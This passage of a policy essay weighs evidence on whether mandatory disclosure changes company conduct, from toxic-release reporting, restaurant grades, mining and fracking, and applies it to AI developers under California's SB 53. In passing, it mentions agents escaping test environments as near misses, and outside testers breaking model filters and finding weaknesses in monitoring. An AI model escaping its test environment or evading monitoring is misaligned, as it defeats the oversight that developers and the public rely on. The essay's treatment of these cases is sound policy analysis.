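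A company can also sue a watchdog for defamation. American law makes such a suit hard to win when the plaintiff is a public figure, and California lets courts dismiss weak suits over public debate early and make the company pay the watchdog's legal fees. These rules protect a watchdog best when it can show that it checked its claims carefully. They help less once a suit has begun, because the watchdog has to pay a lawyer before it can recover any money. Larger funders could share that risk by paying into a joint legal defence fund, which would also make it harder for a company to silence small groups one at a time.

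## Judging whether disclosure changes what companies do

Watchdogs spend money and take legal risks because they hope companies will behave more safely when somebody is checking. The transparency scores have changed what some AI companies publish, but it is much harder to prove that they have changed how companies treat their models. Economists have spent decades studying whether disclosure changes the conduct of polluters, restaurants and mines. Some disclosure laws do seem to have changed conduct, though one of the most famous supposed successes probably didn't.

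### Separating conduct from paperwork

Suppose a law makes AI developers publish how often testers get past their filters, and within a year the average falls from 20 to 10 percent. The law may have led companies to improve their filters. But they may also have hired weaker testers or narrowed what counts as getting past a filter. Or someone may have invented a better filter that every company adopted, including those the law doesn't cover.

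A researcher who doubts the companies' figures needs an outcome measured by someone else, such as how often a government laboratory succeeds when it attacks every model in the same way. She also needs a comparison group of companies that the law doesn't cover. If the laboratory's success rate fell from 20 to 10 percent at companies under the law and from 20 to 14 percent at the others, six of the ten points probably had nothing to do with the law, which leaves an effect of four points.

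Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, and whether something else happened to one of them when the law took effect. They can also run a placebo test, which applies the method where there should be no effect, such as in a place that never had the law. If they find an effect there, something else is probably responsible.

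### Toxic chemicals

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, one of the most admired disclosure laws in the United States, in 1986, after the Bhopal chemical disaster in India. Factories above a certain size must report the toxic chemicals they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Between 1988 and 1995, reported releases and transfers of waste fell by more than 45 percent. Fung and O'Rourke (2000), in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, argued that the inventory had probably cut toxic chemicals more than any other EPA rule of the time, at a cost of about $23 million a year. They thought it worked because campaigners could easily identify the worst polluters and focus on them.

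But the factories estimated their own releases, and the EPA inspected only about 3 percent of them each year. Fung and O'Rourke acknowledged that some of the reductions existed only on paper. Some companies, for example, reclassified on-site recycling as part of the production process, which lowered their figures without lowering their emissions. EPA air monitors didn't always show drops as large as the factories reported. Reports on lead later became more accurate, according to *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014). That makes the trend harder to interpret, because a change in accuracy can look like a change in pollution.

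A more basic problem is that researchers can't compare toxic releases before and after the law, because nobody tracked them before 1987. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) found that the large drop in toxic releases reported by oil refineries came as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, which other laws already regulated. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have been a by-product of conventional regulation.

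Bui also questioned the evidence that investors had punished polluters. Earlier studies found that polluters' share prices fell when the EPA published the data. But the EPA published every company's data on the same day, so one bad day for the whole industry could look like many separate reactions. When Bui corrected for this, she found no significant effect on oil companies. She concluded that disclosure most likely worked through state and local governments, which used the data to make stricter rules. California's plan to gather information first and regulate later relies on much the same mechanism.

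### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display to customers. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, that customers paid more attention to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California. The fall in illness made the study famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the adoption debates it identified.

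Ho and colleagues had meant to build on the study with a trial in Seattle, but found that food-poisoning admissions varied too much to show even a 20 percent effect. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added illnesses that laboratories had confirmed. The new data showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced its grades, as these figures for salmonella cases per 100,000 people show:

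| | 1995 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | Change, 1997 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from 1998) | 23.6 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 | −41% |
| Orange County (no grades) | 25.5 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 | −46% |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found almost the same "effect". When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected a flaw in the model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

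Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in an article with the same title. They confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen compared with central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found nothing significant. This explanation would also require the grades to have helped Orange County at least as much as Los Angeles, which seems unlikely. The simpler explanation for the fall is that an outbreak ended when egg producers cleaned up.

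Daniel Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so the grades may still have changed restaurants. But inspectors decide the scores, and the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure schemes, mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. It also cites Ho's research on grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. His *Fudging the Nudge* covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. Scores for AI companies could also become more lenient if raters depend on the companies' goodwill.

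Disclosure can also do harm. Ho and colleagues cite research on report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that the report cards had left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. An AI developer can similarly avoid tests that its model might fail.

### Mines and fracking wells

The evidence from mining is stronger. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to put their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up these violations on a government website, so the law changed only how widely the information spread.

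Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners weren't registered. Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. Productivity also fell, which raised labour costs by the equivalent of about 0.9 percent of revenue. The fall in productivity makes the safety result more believable, because a company that only improved its paperwork would have had little reason to produce less.

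Government inspectors write the citations, so companies couldn't lower the figure by reporting less. Inspectors might have started recording serious violations as minor ones, but Christensen and colleagues found no increase in the citations that companies could leave out of their financial reports. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends for a decade before the law. They had also responded similarly to a 2006 safety law, which covered every mine and was also passed after fatal accidents. This makes public anger about the explosion a less likely explanation.

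Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its shares fell by 0.41 percent on average. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. The same violation had a larger effect when the company reported it to investors than when it appeared only on the government website. AI developers' safety reports are public too, but a breach of a safety framework might get more attention in a stock-market filing than deep in a long system card.

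The best study of disclosure and pollution concerns fracking, which extracts oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure. Between 2010 and 2015, many states began requiring companies to publish the location of each new well and the chemicals in the fluid. Many observers doubted that this would change companies' practices. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) tested whether it did by tracking four salts that are common in fracking wastewater. The study used 325,351 water measurements taken in 16 states between 2006 and 2019 by public agencies and others, so it didn't rely on the drillers' reports.

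The researchers compared areas with fracking wells to nearby areas without them, before and after each state's law. Concentrations of the salts fell by 9 to 14 percent, though the fall in one of them, bromide, was generally not statistically significant. An earlier version by Bonetti and colleagues (2023) put the range at 9 to 17 percent. As a placebo test, the researchers looked at areas with only conventional drilling, which the laws didn't cover, and found no significant fall. They also accounted for other new rules on drilling and wastewater.

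The timing also fits, because salt levels typically rise 91 to 180 days after drilling begins, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater, and these spikes were 22 percent smaller after the laws took effect. Companies also had fewer spills. They drilled slightly fewer new wells, but most of the improvement came from running wells more carefully. The health benefit is less certain, because earlier work by the same researchers found concentrations well below toxic levels.

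The laws made companies disclose the chemicals they pumped into wells, but not the contents of the wastewater that came out, which was usually the bigger danger to rivers. Companies improved their handling of wastewater anyway. Bonetti and colleagues attribute this to public pressure. Local news coverage, protests and volunteering at anti-fracking groups all increased soon after the laws took effect. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and in areas where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells. Counties with newspapers may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the fall in salts, but they suggest that disclosure works better where someone reads and publicizes it.

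Besides public pressure, disclosure may work by letting companies learn from one another. Power plants that had to disclose their greenhouse gases cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7 percent, according to Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. Bonetti and colleagues cite a separate study of the same programme, which attributes its effect to companies comparing themselves with one another and learning from it. But companies can learn more than safer methods from disclosures, and there is some evidence that frackers used them to copy the chemical mixtures of more productive wells. AI developers similarly justify redacting some details on the grounds that they could help rivals build stronger models faster.

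### When non-profits read the statements

Like SB 53, the UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 relies on company statements that few customers will read. Businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a statement each year on what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains, but they can comply by stating that they have done nothing.

Non-profits did much of the reading. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre collected thousands of statements in a public registry. In 2021, after five years of monitoring, it reported that about two in five companies weren't complying with the act and that the government hadn't obtained an injunction against any of them. It concluded that the act hadn't significantly improved company practice. The centre had no comparison group and couldn't measure forced labour directly, so its evidence on conduct is weaker than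 its evidence on missing and inadequate statements. But its work shows that competent readers can spend years finding failures without anyone acting on them.

### Whether specialist readers make the difference

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions that people already make. Users have to receive the information when they need it, in a form they can understand, and then choose differently because of it. The company has to notice their choices and have a reason to respond. The book uses Los Angeles restaurant grades as its model, because a diner sees the grade at the door, just before deciding whether to go in.

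The doubts about food poisoning take away their best-known success, but other evidence fits the theory. The mining law put safety records into reports that investors already read. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco that added hygiene scores to restaurants' pages on Yelp, a review site. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent and made the restaurant less likely to receive a second warning.

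Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" in 2011. Disclosure works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well. People already face far more disclosures about mortgages, medical treatment, privacy and much else than they could ever read, and most would rather not study any of them. Legislators keep adding more because disclosure is cheap and hardly anyone opposes it.

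Much of this argument doesn't apply to specialists. A biologist who evaluates AI models for a living wants to read the biology section of a system card and can understand it. One person could also manage the reading. If ten developers each published six 150-page reports a year, there would be 9,000 pages to read, which at ten pages an hour would take 900 hours, or about half a working year. Checking the claims would take much longer, but a few small organisations could do it for everyone else. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* makes a similar case for publishing detailed inspection data, because skilled intermediaries can examine whether a grading scheme works and explain the results to consumers.

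Other parts of the argument still apply, since legislators can ask for the wrong information and companies can write vaguely for experts as easily as for consumers. A diner who sees a C on the door can eat somewhere else, and the restaurant loses a sale. But a watchdog isn't a customer, so its finding has to reach someone with leverage, and that step failed under the Modern Slavery Act. Having specialists read disclosures therefore answers Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections about reading and understanding, but not their objection that people won't act on what they read.

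### How far the comparison reaches AI

Researchers disagree about how far safety practices from other industries apply to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes three views. Some people would transfer the controls of safety-critical industries with little change. Others have found that aviation's methods for finding hazards work on AI but need continuous monitoring after release. A third group would follow a different industry's example for each type of harm. Kierans and colleagues favour this third approach and consider nuclear power the closest parallel for rare catastrophes. They cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, where "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts let safety problems persist despite formal compliance. An AI company could similarly publish every required document and still avoid the most important questions.

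There are good reasons to expect disclosure to change what AI developers do. Watchdogs can follow each developer closely because there are only a few. The developers are famous, and journalists want to write about them. A researcher can also test a released model and know exactly who made it, whereas salt in a river was hard to trace to one driller.

The small number of companies makes any effect hard to prove. Suppose a law covered three of six developers, chosen at random, and those three then improved the most. That would happen by chance 1 time in 20 even if the law did nothing. Legislators also don't choose at random, and SB 53 gives its main duties to the developers with the highest revenues, which have many other reasons to behave differently from small ones. Developers sell much the same models everywhere, so California's law probably affects their conduct in Texas too, and Texas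 can't serve as a comparison.

Disclosure's effect is also hard to measure when the harm is rare. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader pointed out in an earlier version of their paper that a few outbreaks caused most hospital admissions for food poisoning, so even a well-designed study could miss a large effect. Catastrophes are much rarer than outbreaks. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year and disclosure cuts it to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without one would be 82 percent without disclosure and 90 percent with it. Someone who was 50 percent confident that disclosure had this effect should be only about 53 percent confident after ten years without a catastrophe.

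When disasters are rare, researchers usually count smaller, more frequent events instead. Christensen and colleagues counted injuries and citations because mining disasters were too rare. The AI equivalents would be near misses, such as agents that escape a test environment. But developers report most of these themselves, and a company that monitors its agents better will find more of them. Its incident count could therefore rise even as its conduct improved. Dismissing monitoring staff could also lower the count.

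There is also no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, and therefore count history, simulations and careful reasoning as evidence for policy. Such evidence is a sensible basis for deciding whether to try disclosure, but it can't establish whether disclosure worked. Models also change quickly, which makes the effect of disclosure harder to judge. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating went from High for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 to Critical for GPT-6 Astra in September. The company could have greatly improved its safeguards between the two releases and still have released a more dangerous model.

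### What has changed at AI developers since 2025

No study of AI developers comes close to the work on mines and fracking. The direct evidence consists mostly of single cases, and each has other possible causes:

| Change in conduct | How disclosure or scrutiny may have contributed | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | It had publicly promised them in its framework | It decided for itself that they were needed, and narrowed its security standard the same month |
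| Anthropic found a fourth break-in and searched 481 million transcripts (2026) | It found the missing records while gathering material for METR | It was already searching for break-ins, and the account is its own |
| OpenAI promised stronger controls on its agents (2026) | Hugging Face had made the attack public | The attack was reason enough to act |
| Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models (November 2026) | METR had published its finding of faster progress 25 days earlier | Anthropic already had the underlying data, and it was under pressure over the break-ins |

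The case of Claude Opus 4 is fairly good evidence that a published promise can matter, because leaving out the safeguards would have embarrassed Anthropic. Outsiders could also test the new filters themselves. But a company that cared enough to make the promise might have added the filters without publishing anything.

The fourth break-in shows most clearly how scrutiny can work, but an evaluator's access to internal records led to the discovery, not a published document. Outside testers also found weaknesses in the companies' monitoring systems through access rather than published documents. The evidence that investigators with access find faults is therefore stronger than the evidence that public reports make companies safer.

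Some evidence points the other way. Within five months of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and OpenAI designated a vaguer framework under the law. Both companies may have had other reasons, but these changes are what one would expect if a legal duty to keep promises led companies to promise less. OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex came only five weeks after the law took effect.

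None of this shows that SB 53 has failed. Its effect on safety is plausible but unproven. The law had been in force for less than a year, and it may have prevented breaches that nobody will ever hear about.

Researchers could learn more if they began measuring now, before Illinois's audits start in 2028. Otherwise they could have no earlier figures for comparison, as happened with the Toxics Release Inventory law. An independent laboratory could begin attacking every major model's filters for a fixed number of hours, with testers of similar skill, and publish the results each time. It could also keep the older models and attack them again whenever its methods improved, to check whether a change in the results came from the attacks or the filters. If filters became much harder to beat after the audits began, the laboratory would still need to rule out other causes, but it wouldn't have to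 rely on the companies' own figures.
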